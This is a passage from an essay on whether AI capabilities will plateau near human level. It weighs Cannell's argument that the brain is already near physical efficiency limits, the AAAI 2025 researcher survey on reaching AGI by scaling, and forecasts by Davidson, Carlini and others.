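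### Whether the brain is already efficient

The strongest challenge to premise 2 of the coincidence argument comes from people who think evolution optimized the brain well. In a forum post, *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a machine of its size. If so, engineers would have to make most of the remaining possible improvements in chips just to match it.

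The argument begins with Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a joule is enough for at most $3 \times 10^{20}$ erasures. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures for each arithmetic operation, so a chip at the limit could do $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule. Current chips do about $10^{13}$, so they estimate that there are 6 orders of magnitude left to gain.

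Cannell considers the bare limit useless in practice, because a switch that uses so little energy is either extremely slow or wrong half the time. A reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, roughly 50 times the bare limit, and sending a signal takes about another electronvolt per nanometre of wire. By this standard, he estimates that 2021 graphics processors are within 1 or 2 orders of magnitude of their practical limit, and that the brain is within about 1, given its size.

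He explains the brain's slowness in a similar way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. A brain running at a computer's speed would need about 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts. He argues that with so little power, a huge, slow memory is better than a small, fast one.

Critics have disputed parts of Cannell's physics. He calculates that a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would heat up to about 1,180 kelvin, but his formula is for objects that lose heat only by radiation, while brains and chips lose most of theirs to blood or a heat sink. He replied that a smaller surface still limits how much heat a coolant can carry away. Critics also pointed to reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so isn't subject to Landauer's limit. Cannell thinks it might work in the long run but is far from practical.

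Even if Cannell is right about the brain's energy efficiency, that limits the cost of running an AI more than its performance. The brain runs on about 10 watts. If an artificial brain needed 1,000 times as much power, a 100-megawatt data centre could still run 10,000 of them. Chess and Go programs passed the best players without needing to be as energy-efficient as a brain.

The coincidence argument depends more on the brain's software, meaning how well its learning methods suit the tasks people care about, and Cannell's post doesn't directly address this. In later discussion he argued that evolution probably made the brain's learning algorithm efficient, as it did the hardware. Critics answered that people with very similar brains differ enormously in how well they do science, so most of them can't be close to the best possible. Cannell attributed these differences to small variations in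 hardware multiplied by different experiences, and noted that some abilities have drawbacks, such as a longer childhood.

Both sides may be partly right. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction on a small energy budget, and they may be close to optimal for that. But the ability to prove theorems or design drugs did little to help our ancestors survive, so there could still be a lot of room above the human brain in mathematics or medicine.

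### What AI researchers expect

Expert opinion is a different kind of evidence from a theorem or a fitted curve. Researchers know about difficulties that no benchmark measures, but their forecasts also depend on which methods they use and who employs them.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a widely reported survey with a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). 76% of the survey's respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, but the field has no agreed definition or test for it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

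About two-thirds of the survey's 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and a fifth in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If as few people answered the questions on AGI as those on embodied AI, the 76% would represent about 110 people, mostly ones with a particular interest in the subject.

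The wording is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" might mean only larger models trained on more text, or it might include reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of thought. News reports sometimes narrowed the question. A caption in Barfield's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* describes it as being about scaling up large language models (LLMs). Someone who thinks LLMs alone will fall short might be more hopeful about everything researchers now build around them.

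The answers are also at least 19 months old. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and better software around the models, so it is unclear whether that progress supports the majority's view or counts against it. If the respondents meant that larger models alone would not be enough, later events haven't proved them wrong.

### One approach or every approach

The majority in the AAAI survey doubted that one set of methods would reach general intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than that no machine will pass human level. Many respondents seem to have had a different route in mind. About 62% said that at least half of a system would have to use symbolic AI, which applies logical rules to explicit facts, for the system to reach human-level reasoning. The panel's chapter on embodied AI found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to building agents that match or exceed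 human performance. The chapter on reasoning noted that programs using formal logic already reason at "decidedly superhuman" levels in mathematics and engineering.

A system could also fall short of general intelligence but still outperform every person at most individual tasks. According to The Decoder, the researchers listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events. An AI without these abilities could do poorly as an employee but still excel at mathematics. So even if the majority is right, the limit could be below human level on some tasks and far above it on others.

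The best-known individual critics also mostly make the narrower claim. LeCun's argument about compounding errors applies to models that write one token at a time, and Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to go beyond what people know. Of the sources discussed here, only *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that AI of every kind will level off near human knowledge.

People who expect rapid progress also disagree about how far it will go. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI systems doing AI research will make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will make more than ten years of progress in that time. They cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that such a burst would continue past one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

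Incentives make all these views harder to weigh. Barfield reports that leaders of major AI companies claim machines will soon overtake human intelligence, and that many researchers regard the claim as marketing. Academics can be biased too. Of those who answered the AAAI survey's questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their research, so many had a professional interest in what AI reasoning still lacks.

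Carlini, who announced in March 2025 that he was about to join Anthropic, gives an unusually wide forecast. He wouldn't be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful intellectual tasks within three to five years, or if they only became somewhat better and cheaper. He considers something in between more likely. His range is wide partly because he thought until about 2021 that language models were toys with no practical use, and he now says he was clearly wrong. He suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name in advance a specific result that would change their mind.

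He also points out that progress can stop for reasons unrelated to technical limits. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved over the following five. The Moon landings ended in 1972, although rockets had not reached a physical limit. The cost of the largest language model training runs rose from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions in 2024. If that spending stopped, progress might stall below, near or above human level, and the stalling point would be weak evidence of how far the training approach could have gone.
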